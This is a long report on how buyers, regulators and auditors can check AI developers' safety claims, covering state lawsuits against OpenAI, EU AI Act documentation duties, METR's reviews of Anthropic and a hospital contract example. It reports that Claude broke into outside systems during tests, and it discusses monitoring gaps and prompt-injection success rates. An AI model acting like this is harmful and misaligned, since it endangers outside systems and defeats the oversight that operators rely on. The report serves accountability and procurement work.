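Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI on 1 June 2026. Its attorney general, James Uthmeier, alleges that the company and its chief executive, Sam Altman, concealed serious risks of ChatGPT and suppressed internal safety warnings (Florida Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*). The suit contains ten claims, including deceptive practices, negligence and fraudulent misrepresentation, and seeks damages and up to $10,000 per violation (PPC Land, *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks*, 2026). Uthmeier named Altman personally, which gives other executives a reason to check what their companies publish about safety.

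By the time California filed its case, at least eight states were suing OpenAI over ChatGPT, according to the Associated Press. The states allege that the chatbot harms children and deceives adults, for instance by giving dangerous medical advice and encouraging paranoia. OpenAI replied that it had built protections for children into ChatGPT and would keep improving it. Responding to Florida's account of two shootings, the company said its models had repeatedly encouraged the suspects to seek help, according to Action News Jax. No court has decided any of these claims yet. Most of them concern people who use ChatGPT at home, so they provide little information about the products that businesses buy. But a hospital's lawyers could cite any ruling on whether a general assurance of safety can be deceptive.

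In July 2023 The Washington Post reported that the FTC was investigating whether OpenAI had broken consumer-protection law, and had asked OpenAI for any research on how well people understand the accuracy of its products' answers. In September 2025 the FTC ordered OpenAI and six other companies to explain how they assess the safety of chatbots that act as companions. These inquiries are not accusations, and neither appears to have led to a case against OpenAI.

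Business customers can also sue for themselves. The Daily Journal's *Business owner sues OpenAI over ChatGPT's allegedly faulty legal guidance* (2026) reports that a business owner in California alleged in July 2026 that OpenAI misrepresented ChatGPT's ability to give reliable business and legal advice, and that this led to defective confidentiality agreements. Unlike Bonta, the owner will generally have to prove reliance and a loss.

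### What a buyer can get from a public case

The lawsuit helps buyers mainly by making information available. Bonta can demand internal records before he sues, which a hospital normally cannot. His complaint has already revealed more loss-of-control incidents than OpenAI had disclosed publicly. If the case goes to trial, much of the evidence will probably become public, although companies often persuade courts to keep commercially sensitive documents sealed. The hospital could use this information to question its vendor, or to show what the vendor knew when it made a particular statement.

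A judgment against the developer could help more directly. In *Parklane Hosiery v. Shore* (1979), the Supreme Court let shareholders suing a company rely on findings a court had already made against it in a Securities and Exchange Commission case. A hospital might similarly not have to prove that a statement was false, though it would still have to prove its own loss. A settlement in which the company admits nothing provides no such findings, so most companies have a strong reason to settle, as Pieces and Evolv did.

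The hospital has no say in whether that happens. An authority chooses which statements to challenge and when to stop, and its priorities can change with the government. In December 2025 the FTC cancelled its year-old order against Rytr, whose AI tool could write fake customer reviews, after the Trump administration told it to review orders that unduly burdened AI innovation. Public cases are also slow, and they generally don't extend the deadline for a customer's own lawsuit. A hospital that waits several years to see how California's case ends could lose the right to sue, unless OpenAI agrees in writing to pause the deadline.

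A buyer can get some of the benefit through its own contract, without depending on the authority's choices. The contract could let the buyer cancel, with a refund for the unused period, if a court order or settlement requires the vendor to correct or stop making a claim about the product's safety or accuracy. The clause should apply whether or not the vendor admits wrongdoing, since vendors usually don't. Such a clause would have let a Texas hospital cancel its contract with Pieces after the 2024 settlement, and Baltimore's schools cancel theirs with Evolv.

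## Documentation duties in the European Union

The EU's AI Act gives firms that build products on another company's AI model a right to documentation about that model. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission, the EU's executive body, has been able to fine developers that break this rule. But the documentation mostly covers what the model is for and how to connect to it. The regulator gets most of the safety evidence, and the Act gives nobody a right to compensation if a document is wrong.

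### Who receives which documents

The Act calls these firms downstream providers. The term covers a company that sells hospitals a letter-reading assistant built on another developer's model. The model's developer owes no documentation under these rules to a hospital that buys the finished assistant, because that hospital is not a downstream provider. A hospital that builds its own assistant on the model and uses it under its own name probably qualifies as one.

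Article 53 of the EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models (those that can do many different tasks) to keep two sets of documents. The first describes how the developer trained and tested the model and includes its evaluation results. National authorities and the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models, see this set only if they ask for it. The second is for providers that build the model into their own AI systems, and must give them "a good understanding of the capabilities and limitations" of the model. Developers of free, open-source models don't have to keep either set unless the model is among the most capable.

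The European Commission's *Annex XII* lists the minimum contents of the downstream set, including the model's intended tasks, its acceptable use policy, its licence, the maximum size of its inputs and outputs, and the type and origin of its training data. Test results are not on the list, so a developer could supply every item without saying how well the model resists prompt injection. A firm could reasonably argue that it can't understand the model's limitations without test results, but no court appears to have ruled on this.

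Developers of the most capable models, which the Act describes as having "systemic risk", have further duties under Article 55. They must evaluate the model, including by attacking it to find weaknesses. They must also reduce any systemic risks, protect the model against theft and report serious incidents to the AI Office. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of California's threshold.

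The table combines these duties with the voluntary Code of Practice described below.

| Information | Downstream provider | AI Office | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intended uses, acceptable use policy, input and output formats | Yes | On request | If the developer chooses |
| Training data | Type and origin | More detail, on request | A summary |
| Number of parameters (a measure of the model's size) | A range | The exact figure, on request | If the developer chooses |
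| Reasons for the main training decisions | No | On request | If the developer chooses |
| Results of evaluations | Not on the minimum list | On request; for the most capable models, in a report before release | At most a summary, under the Code |
| Serious incidents | No | Yes, for the most capable models | No general duty |

### The Code of Practice

Independent experts wrote the Code, published in July 2025, to help developers comply with the Act. Its most useful part for buyers is the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models, Transparency Chapter* by Oliver and Bommasani (2025), which contains a model documentation form. The form marks each item as intended for downstream providers, the AI Office or national authorities. Downstream providers sometimes receive less than the Act appears to require. For example, Annex XII lists the "number of parameters", but under the form they receive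 only a range, the highest being more than a trillion.

Developers that sign the chapter also promise to answer a downstream provider's request for further information within 14 days, barring exceptional circumstances. The request must be for information the provider needs to understand the model or to meet its own duties under the Act, and the developer may protect its trade secrets. Signatories must check the quality of their documentation, update it and keep old versions for ten years after the model's release. The old versions could settle a dispute about what a document said when a provider relied on it, if the provider can get them.

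The European Commission's *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025) applies only to developers of the most capable models. They must write a safety framework and, according to ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025), send the AI Office a Model Report before putting a model on the market. The report describes the model, its systemic risks as assessed by the developer, and the steps taken to reduce them. Developers publish summaries of both documents only where necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks. OpenAI wrote its Frontier Governance Framework partly to meet the chapter's requirements.

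A Model Report may contain much of the same information as a system card, but buyers have no right to see it. They can still ask the developer to warrant that the system card is consistent with the Model Report it gave the AI Office. A developer should find that easy to accept if the two documents agree.

### What a signature tells a buyer

The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed 21 full signatories in September 2026, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI had signed only the safety chapter. Meta and the Chinese developers Alibaba and Moonshot were not on the list.

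A signatory can rely on the Code to show that it complies with the Act. A developer that doesn't sign has the same legal duties but must show the European Commission another adequate way of meeting them. The Commission concentrates on checking whether signatories follow the Code, according to its *AI Office invites providers to sign the GPAI Code of Practice*. It also takes their commitments into account when setting a fine. But Oliver and Bommasani warn in their chapter that following the Code is not "conclusive evidence" of compliance. Signing also doesn't create a contract with customers, so a firm that waits 15 days for a developer's answer can't sue it for breaking the Code.

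A developer's refusal to sign the Code is weak evidence about its model's safety. Meta said in July 2025 that the Code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act, and a careful company could hold that view. The buyer should ask how the developer meets Article 53, since the developer needs an answer for the Commission anyway. The buyer can also ask for the 14-day deadline to be included in the contract. Refusing both the Code and that clause is more informative than refusing the Code alone. Buyers should also request the clause from xAI, because the chapter it signed does not contain the promises to downstream providers.

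### Enforcement by December 2026

Article 53 has applied since August 2025, but developers have until August 2027 to make models released before August 2025 comply. In July 2026 the EU amended the AI Act, postponing its rules for high-risk AI systems, such as some used in medicine and recruitment, but leaving Article 53 unchanged. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) gives the new dates for the high-risk rules as 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028.

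The European Commission can now demand information, test a model, require a developer to reduce risks, and restrict or recall the model. The AI Office calls technical discussions with developers its "first tool of choice" in *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, and says it may use the formal powers if discussions aren't enough.

The European Commission sent its first formal requests for information in late August. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August, and Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* to 29 August. According to Mondaq, one group of requests concerned safety, security and outside evaluations, and another went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data or taken part in the informal discussions.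 The Commission has not named the recipients. Mondaq mentions no request about the documentation developers owe downstream providers, so that duty may not have been an early priority.

In September, after the incidents involving OpenAI's agents, a spokesman said the Commission could recall models "in extreme cases" (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). As of early December, no recall or fine under these rules appears to have been made public.

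The European Commission's *Article 101* sets the maximum fine at 3% of a developer's annual worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A developer with a turnover of €20 billion could owe up to €600 million, far more than the $1 million per violation in California. To impose a fine, the Commission must find that the developer acted intentionally or negligently. None of the money goes to the firms that received bad documentation.

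### Model clauses for public buyers

Public bodies can also use a set of model contract clauses, which a group of public buyers supported by the European Commission updated in March 2025. The set has a full version for high-risk systems and a lighter one for other systems. Both are voluntary, and the Commission's *Model contractual clauses for the public procurement of High-Risk AI* (2025) carries a disclaimer that it is not an official Commission position. Private companies can use the clauses too, according to Cooley's *Model Contractual Clauses for AI Procurement in the EU*.

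Three clauses in the high-risk version bear on safety documents:

- **Documentation:** the supplier hands over technical documentation that lets the public body, or somebody acting for it, assess whether the system meets the contract's requirements.
- **Audit:** the supplier cooperates with audits by or for the public body.
- **Conformity:** the supplier puts the system through the conformity assessment that the Act prescribes, a formal check against its requirements, before delivering it.

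The documentation clause is the easiest to adapt to a general-purpose model that the supplier accesses through an interface. The supplier can document its own product and pass on what the developer gave it, if the developer's confidentiality terms allow. An audit can cover the supplier's filters, instructions and records, but the supplier normally has no right to send auditors to the developer's offices. The conformity clause does not fit a model, because the Act requires conformity assessments only for high-risk systems. No conformity certificate therefore exists for the underlying model, even if a public hospital demands one.

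The clauses also need much work before anyone can sign them. Sanchez-Graells, in *No meaningful progress on EU model clauses for AI procurement*, argues that buyers hoping for "plug and play" guidance will be disappointed, because they have to fill in the annexes that contain the requirements. The clauses don't cover liability either, so a public body still has to negotiate what the supplier pays if the documentation is wrong.

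### A Dutch firm with the wrong documentation

Suppose a software firm in Utrecht sells hospitals an assistant that summarises patients' files, using a model it accesses through the developer's interface. According to the developer's documentation, the model can read 500 pages at once, but the service processes only the first 400 and gives no error message. After eight months, a doctor notices that a summary has left out an allergy recorded near the end of a long file. Nobody is harmed, but the firm, which has paid the developer €40,000, spends €150,000 rechecking old summaries.

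The firm should first save the documentation, with its date and version number, and ask the developer in writing to correct it. Signatories provide pages for such requests, such as Google's *EU AI Act Model Documentation Point Of Contact*. The firm has a strong case under Article 53 because Annex XII lists maximum input size. Although the article does not use the word "accurate", a false figure can't give anyone a good understanding of a model's limitations. If the figure was right until the developer changed the service, the developer failed to keep the documentation up to date.

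If the developer refuses, the firm can complain to the AI Office. The European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026) explains that the firm must send a signed form by email, show that it is a downstream provider and give enough information for the Commission to assess the complaint. The firm can't complain anonymously. PPC Land's *EU AI Office opens three complaint routes covering Google and Meta systems* adds that the developer can access the file to defend itself and the Commission keeps personal data from the complaint for ten years after closing the case. A small firm may hesitate to accuse the company its product depends on.

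The AI Office would probably start by talking to the developer, which might be enough to get the figure corrected. If the European Commission opens formal proceedings because of the complaint, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) requires it to hear the firm before deciding to close them without a fine. The regulation gives the firm no such right if the Commission never opens proceedings, and no access to the developer's documents. The Commission can order temporary measures in urgent cases involving a risk of serious damage to health, but a prompt correction would probably make them unnecessary here.

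To recover its €150,000, the firm needs a claim under its contract or general law. If the developer is OpenAI, the firm can use the warranty in OpenAI's standard terms that the service will match its "Documentation". That term covers this document much more clearly than it covers a system card. The cap would still limit recovery to €40,000, and OpenAI could argue that the cost of rechecking summaries is an excluded consequential loss. Anthropic's and Google's standard terms contain no such warranty.

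If the firm had negotiated a contract under Dutch law, it could claim damages for breach of a promise about input size. It might also have the contract annulled for mistake, but only if it would have refused the same terms had it known the true limit. The firm would find that hard to show if most patients' files were under 400 pages.

Dutch law also allows claims for harm caused by breaking a statutory duty, if the duty is meant to protect against that kind of harm. The firm has a good argument that this duty is, because developers owe the documentation to firms like it. But no court appears to have decided such a case under Article 53, and the developer would argue that its liability cap also applies to this claim.

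The hospitals can claim against the firm if it repeated the 500-page figure to them as a warranty, and the firm may recover little of what it pays them. The firm could have found the error before signing the hospital contracts by giving the model a 500-page file and asking about the last page.

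## Independent audits of developers' safety claims

An outside auditor can read logs, test records and internal messages that a developer would not show a customer. But third-party audits of AI developers, with stated criteria and access to evidence, are still rare. The closest examples are the reviews of Anthropic that the evaluation group METR published in 2026. Each time, METR agreed that the risk was low but criticised how Anthropic had supported or presented its case. A buyer who knows only that METR agreed would miss most of its findings. Illinois will require yearly audits from 2028, but these will check whether a developer follows its own safety framework, which may require little.

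### METR's October review

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, covers the company's models up to 15 July. Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as low. It argued that the models probably lacked strong abilities to act covertly, that severe and widespread misalignment was very unlikely to have escaped its notice, and that monitoring and other safeguards would probably limit most of the remaining harm.

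Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, without access to Anthropic's systems, and called their review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could have vetoed the review's publication or redacted any part of it, but did neither. METR made small changes after Anthropic commented on a draft, but kept its conclusions.

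The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right about the risk, mainly because they thought the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They gave less weight to the safeguards and alignment training. The argument from limited capability will weaken as models improve, so buyers can't assume the conclusion applies to next year's model.

They also called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" because they weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk. If a test would probably give a good result whether or not the model had a serious problem, a good result is weak evidence that the model has none.

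The internal report contained examples that Anthropic had left out of the public one. After reading them, the reviewers thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. A careful reader of the public documents could therefore have overestimated the monitoring and had no way to correct the mistake. This doesn't show that a hospital's assistant is poorly monitored, because much of the report's account of monitoring concerns Anthropic's own use of its models.

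### The speed-up that the August report understated

On 5 November METR published two more documents on how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research. Anthropic gave METR far more evidence for these than it had before. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR analysed internal data supplied over about 11 weeks. According to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the data included test scores for unreleased models, and METR also held about 15 interviews with key staff. In a few cases Anthropic withheld information it considered too sensitive.

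METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast. METR thought AI assistance with the research probably accounted for most of the speed-up.

In its public August report, Anthropic acknowledged a large speed-up from AI but put it at less than double. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version that METR read. In that version, Anthropic's central estimate was just below a factor of two, and Anthropic thought this was more likely to be too high than too low. But it added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated that one of Anthropic's main indicators implied a factor of 1.97.

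METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR also concluded that the public report "overall understates" the acceleration. The size of the acceleration mattered because a doubling is central to the policy threshold that Anthropic told investors on 10 November it had met.

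A lawyer would have trouble calling the August sentence false, since Anthropic's best estimate was below two. The better complaint is that it was a half-truth, a statement that misleads by omission. American courts can treat a half-truth as misrepresentation, but a customer would first need to know what the company had left out. Here the customer would have learned that only because an outsider had read both versions.

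The public can't check most of METR's reasoning either. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. METR could still publish its main conclusions, and it included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

Anthropic largely accepted the findings. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Sam McCandlish, a co-founder who oversees the company's scaling policy, wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, though it was hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up the research. He conceded that the redactions make METR's work harder for others to check, but said the details are commercially sensitive and could give other companies "a roadmap" for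 going faster. He also promised a report with Anthropic's own analysis.

His reason is fair for hiding research methods, but it doesn't explain why the August report left out the company's own statement that it might already have passed a factor of two. Publishing that statement would not have helped any competitor.

### What question the auditor answered

A buyer might want an auditor to establish whether a statement is true, whether the company followed its framework, or whether the framework is good enough. Each question needs different evidence, and an auditor may examine only one.

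METR's reviews mostly check whether developers' claims are true, and they show that a claim can be true even if the developer's evidence doesn't establish it. In May METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February report, which rated the risk from automated research as very low. Anthropic had relied partly on a staff survey with a small sample, and had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion based on Anthropic's evidence alone. It agreed because of other evidence that had appeared since the model's release, including its own tests. If an auditor reports only that it agrees with a claim, readers can't tell whether the developer's evidence was sufficient.

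An auditor can't tell whether a company followed its framework without records of what the company did. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic's filters against biological weapons did not run on chats with its contractors from May 2025 to April 2026, as Anthropic disclosed in its August report. A compliance auditor examining this case would ask whether the framework in force at the time required filters on these chats, who knew the filters were off, and why it took eleven months to turn them on. METR's October review covered a different chapter of the August report, so buyers could not have learned about the missing filters from it.

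The third question is about the framework itself. Like OpenAI, Anthropic has a second framework, written for legal compliance. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* quotes Nathan Calvin of Encode, who calls this second framework weaker than the main policy and says it contains no binding provisions on models used only inside the company. Mowshowitz reports that Dario Amodei defended it as necessary for flexibility. If Calvin is right, Anthropic could run a risky model internally and still pass a perfect audit against that document. SaferAI's low scores for the wording of developers' frameworks suggest the same problem across the industry.

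The hospital is mainly interested in a narrow version of the first question, which is whether the safeguards described in the system card are running on the service it pays for. None of METR's three reviews was designed to answer that.

### Illinois, California and the White House

Illinois enacted SB 315 in July 2026. From 2028, large developers must have an outside auditor check each year whether they comply with their safety frameworks, and must publish a summary of the audit. From 2027, the law also bans them from making false statements about the matters it covers. As in California and New York, the state's attorney general very likely enforces the law, so a hospital misled by an audit summary would still need its own legal claim.

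The law addresses only compliance. Like California's SB 53, it gives developers an incentive to promise less. That incentive may be stronger than SB 53's, because an auditor is more likely than an outsider to notice a broken promise. But auditors dislike vague criteria. An auditor who has to decide whether a company "strongly considered" a pause will want meeting minutes, and may report that the promise can't be tested. The embarrassment of such a report would discourage some of the vaguest wording.

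Illinois can act against a false statement during 2027, but no auditor has to look for one that year. A hospital that signs a three-year contract in January 2027 will be at least a year into it before the first audit is due. It can ask the developer now to send each audit summary when it is published, along with any finding that affects the product the hospital uses.

California passed two laws on auditing in September 2026, one on registering AI auditors and the other on independent bodies that verify AI systems. Registration lets a buyer find out who an auditor is and lets the state hold the auditor responsible for bad work, but a registered auditor can still do a superficial job. A verification body's approval shows at most that a system met the standard the body applied. The hospital should read that standard and refuse any contract term that treats approval as proof that the vendor met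 its promises.

The federal arrangement is voluntary but has the earliest date. Reuters reported on 3 December that the White House had announced that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns xAI, had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026. The deadline implements the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which companies signed in September. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls, one of the main things to audit, are due a month later, by 31 January 2027, so the companies will hire auditors before those standards are settled.

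A buyer should give little weight to an announcement on 31 December that a developer has met this deadline, since the developer may have hired an auditor without passing an audit. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) describes the pledge as working with "external auditors or evaluators", so a company might satisfy it by using a firm that tests its models but never checks whether the company kept its commitments.

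### Levels of assurance

Accountants already give different levels of assurance depending on how much checking they do. In a full audit, they give "reasonable assurance", a high but not absolute level of confidence that the accounts are free of material errors. In a cheaper review, they give "limited assurance", usually by saying they noticed nothing to suggest a material problem.

Brundage and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, proposed something similar for AI, with four AI Assurance Levels. At the first, an auditor examines particular systems for a limited time. At the fourth, auditors check the company continuously, using methods meant to work even if the company is trying to deceive them. The paper recommends that developers of advanced models generally start at the first level, and that the leading developers aim for the second in the near term. If auditors adopted these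 levels, a hospital could require a minimum level in a tender without having to design the audit. No regulator appears to require them yet.

Anthropic sorts outside evaluators into its own three tiers, based on their access and freedom to publish. According to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, evaluators in the first tier investigate narrow questions and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Those in the second get more information and can publish without approval, though Anthropic can require redactions. Those in the third also get access similar to an employee's. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, is in the first tier and is reviewing the August report's chapter on chemical and biological weapons. METR has been in the third since October, and six of its staff use Anthropic's offices, computers and internal systems. McCandlish said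 the November assessment was separate from this arrangement.

A buyer needs to know both the auditor's access tier and how much work the auditor did, because an auditor with wide access can still do a weak audit. Narrow access can be enough to settle a narrow question.

### Comparison with financial audits and security certificates

Buyers already rely on audited accounts and security certificates as outside checks. The table compares both with METR's work at Anthropic, using ISO 27001, an international standard for managing information security, as the example certificate.

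| | Audit of a listed US company | ISO 27001 certificate | METR's work at Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | The company's books and records; an auditor refused access can decline to give an opinion | A sample of documents, staff and sites | From one internal report (October review) to employee-like access (current team) |
| Independence | Auditor can't own the client's shares; lead partner must change after five years | Accredited certifier can't also advise the client on the same system | Anthropic's own test, which rules out holding its equity |
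| Who pays | The company, through a committee of independent directors | The company | Donors; Anthropic supplies access and free use of its models |
| Liability | Investors can sue the auditor in some cases | Usually limited by the certifier's contract | No published promise to Anthropic's customers |
| How long it lasts | Covers one financial year | Three years, with yearly checks | Covers the models and period reviewed |

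METR is more financially independent than most accountants because it takes no fee from the companies it evaluates, so it doesn't lose income by criticising one. Arthur Andersen's work for Enron shows what can happen when an auditor depends on such fees. Enron paid it $25 million for auditing and $27 million for consulting and other services in 2000, and it approved accounts that concealed Enron's losses. But METR needs access to do its work, and Anthropic can withdraw that access. NDTV cites experts who worry that Anthropic and OpenAI choose their own reviewers.

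Anthropic is arranging for Faculty, an AI business owned by Accenture, to evaluate its models. Accenture has partnered with Anthropic since December 2025 to help companies adopt Claude. Accenture is large enough not to depend on Anthropic, but it earns money when businesses buy Claude. A buyer should ask whether the people who evaluate the models have any share in that income.

Liability is the weakest point for customers, and the liability rules for financial audits would not help them much either. Investors can sue an auditor under section 11 of the Securities Act over audited accounts in a share offering, but other outsiders have much weaker protection. In *Bily v. Arthur Young* (1992), California's Supreme Court held that an auditor generally owes no duty of care to people who aren't its clients. It made an exception for negligent misrepresentation where the auditor meant to influence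 a particular transaction by a known person or group. A hospital that downloads an audit summary from a website probably falls outside the exception. It would have a better case if the auditor had sent it a letter agreeing that the hospital could rely on the report in deciding whether to buy. Auditors often refuse to write such letters or charge for them, because each one adds to their risk.

The hospital may do better to get the promise from the developer. OpenAI or Anthropic could warrant that it gave the auditor complete and accurate information and told the hospital about every exception the auditor found. If the warranty is false, the hospital can claim against a company it already has a contract with.

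### Objections to audits

One objection is that too few people can do this work. Jacob Krell of Suzu Labs, a security firm, argues in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab". He points out that large banks have whole teams of resident examiners and decades of established process. The METR staff have to keep up with many internal documents while designing their own evaluations, so they will miss things.

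Judging whether a company's models could cause a catastrophe takes rare expertise, but an ordinary security auditor can check much of what a buyer such as a hospital needs to know, including whether a filter was running, whether staff received its alerts and whether anyone switched it off. Thousands of such auditors already do this for cloud services. Having them do it for AI developers too would free the few specialists for the harder questions.

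Preparing for an audit can also help a developer find problems it had missed. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company searched about 141,000 transcripts for cases in which Claude had broken into outside systems during tests, and found three. While gathering transcripts to share with METR, it noticed a set that the search had missed, which contained a fourth incident. It might never have looked at that set without the planned outside review. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found no others of similar severity.

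Developers' main objection is confidentiality. An audit report could reveal training methods to competitors or safeguard weaknesses to attackers. Reuters reported in October that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what reviewers could publish. Anthropic later agreed not to veto METR's findings on risks, incidents and practices. It can still require narrow redactions, and METR can dispute these publicly without revealing what they cover.

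That is a reasonable way to handle research secrets, but readers still have to rely on METR's judgement. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, wants evaluators to publish as much of the underlying evidence as they can. Outsiders could then judge the evaluators too, and companies would find it harder to get away with choosing friendly ones. She also thinks talk of auditing is premature, because developers' claims about losing control of AI are too imprecise to prove or disprove cleanly.

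Her second point is persuasive for claims such as "the risk is low", but much less so for the claim that monitoring covers all tool use, which an auditor can test now. A competitor would also learn little from finding out that the monitoring ran on 178 out of 180 days. Where details are sensitive, the developer can show customers a fuller version under a confidentiality agreement, as cloud companies already do with their security reports.

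The third objection is that audits are too slow. METR's October review appeared 97 days after the date Anthropic's report applied to, and by the end of November Anthropic had released Fable 5.2. An annual audit may describe a model that customers no longer use. Auditors can partly solve this by examining processes that outlast a model, such as a rule that nobody can release a new version until a named person has checked its filters. They can repeat model-specific tests whenever the developer replaces the model. A permanent team like METR's can work faster still, but it has no access to customer data, so it cannot look directly at how Claude handled a particular hospital's letters.

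### What to ask for in an audit report

The hospital should first read the audit report's statement of what the auditor examined and against which criteria. If the auditor assessed compliance with the Frontier Governance Framework, the report is not evidence about prompt injection in referral letters. The report should name the model version, the interface and the dates. An audit of monitoring in one OpenAI interface would not cover another where the monitoring doesn't run.

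The hospital should also ask for these details:

- the evidence the auditor saw, what it asked for and did not get, and whether its conclusions depend on anything redacted
- who chose and paid the auditor, and what other business the two companies do together
- whether the developer could veto or edit the report, and what it changed
- every exception the auditor found, including those the developer has since fixed
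- how the auditor chose its sample, and how large it was.

An auditor's chance of catching a fault depends on the sample size and how long the fault lasted. Suppose an auditor checks the monitoring logs for 25 randomly chosen days out of 180. If the developer had switched the monitoring off for 30 days, the auditor would have less than a 1% chance of missing it. If the monitoring was off for only three days, that chance would be about 64%. To catch a fault that brief, the hospital should ask the auditor to check every day's log automatically, which takes little computing.

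The audit report will also be some months old when the hospital reads it. The hospital should ask the developer for a signed letter stating whether it has changed the model, monitoring or filters since the audit ended, and whether it knows of any failure since then. If the letter is false, the hospital can rely on it in a misrepresentation claim without having to show that the developer meant the old audit report to describe the current system.

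## A worked example: writing a system card into a contract

In this example, an American hospital group wants an assistant that reads referral letters and drafts replies. On 1 October 2026 it signs a three-year contract with a reseller that builds the assistant on GPT-6 Astra, and it pays $2 million at the start of each year. The hospital group, the reseller and the sums are invented, but the safety statements discussed here come from OpenAI's real system card for Astra. Six of these statements interest the hospital group, but only three are worth putting in the contract. Those three are of little use unless the contract also specifies what the reseller owes if one proves false.

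### Choosing the statements

The hospital's staff sort the statements by kind. For each one, they then ask whether it covers the version, settings and use they are buying, who measured it, and whether they can test it themselves.

| Statement about Astra | Kind | Does it fit the hospital's assistant? | Who measured it? | Can the hospital test it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scores 64.7 on HealthBench Professional, a test of answers for clinicians | Measured result | Partly; it covers chat answers, not handling letters | OpenAI | Yes, the test is public |
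| Prompt injection succeeds in 8.5% of scenarios within 15 attempts | Measured result | Partly; the hospital's assistant uses different tools | Gray Swan, an outside company | Yes, with doctored letters |
| 3.0% of simulated office tasks end badly under the default confirmation policy | Measured result that depends on a setting | Only if the reseller uses the policy | OpenAI | Yes |
| OpenAI monitors Astra for misaligned behaviour | Current safeguard | Depends on the interface | Nobody; OpenAI describes its own system | Only through logs or an auditor |
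| Better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol | Judgement | Too general to tell | OpenAI | No |
| OpenAI will not accept further loss of monitoring "beyond a limit" without new ways to demonstrate alignment | Intention | No, it concerns future models | Nobody | No |

The HealthBench score is either true or false, but it is weak evidence of how well the assistant handles referral letters. It would also need careful wording in a contract. The launch post, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, gave 63.4%, and the card has given 64.7% since OpenAI corrected its misconfigured runs. The error apparently made Astra look slightly worse than it was, so a hospital that relied on the old figure lost nothing. The 64.7% also includes a penalty for long answers, without which the score is 68.2%. The hospital leaves HealthBench out of the contract and tests the assistant on its own letters. National Law Review's *Pre-Contract Due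 Diligence and Operational Safeguards for AI Vendor Engagements* (2026) similarly warns that a model tested for safety as a consumer chatbot may not suit decisions about health care.

The Gray Swan result is more useful to the hospital than OpenAI's own figure of 99.79%, because an attacker can write to the hospital more than once. OpenAI's figure is an average over single attacks, while OpenAI reports Gray Swan's as the estimated chance that at least one of 15 attempts succeeds. If every attack had an independent 0.21% chance of success, at least one of 15 attempts would succeed about 3.1% of the time. Gray Swan found 8.5% with a different set of attacks, so the two results don't contradict each other. The staff can run a similar test by sending the assistant 300 doctored letters. If none succeeds, they can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of such attacks would, though a more skilled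 attacker might succeed more often.

The confirmation policy is a set of instructions telling the model when to stop and ask for approval, for example before it sends certain messages. OpenAI tested it on office tasks designed to tempt the model into mistakes. The policy lowered the overall rate of bad outcomes from 3.4% to 3.0%, but the rate for taking data out without permission was 4.5% with the policy and 4.3% without it. The hospital fears a data leak most, so the policy is not enough. OpenAI also describes the policy as a protection it normally gives users of two of its own products, and a reseller that writes its own instructions might leave it out. The hospital therefore asks for a stricter rule, built into the reseller's software, that prevents the assistant from sending anything until a staff member approves it.

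The monitoring doesn't run in every interface. OpenAI also sells Astra through Microsoft Azure and AWS Bedrock but doesn't list either as a place where the monitoring runs, so the hospital has to ask which route the reseller uses. OpenAI can send alerts directly to a business customer's security team, so the hospital asks for those too.

The last two statements are too vague for a contract. OpenAI doesn't even say what its limit on lost monitoring is.

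### The terms

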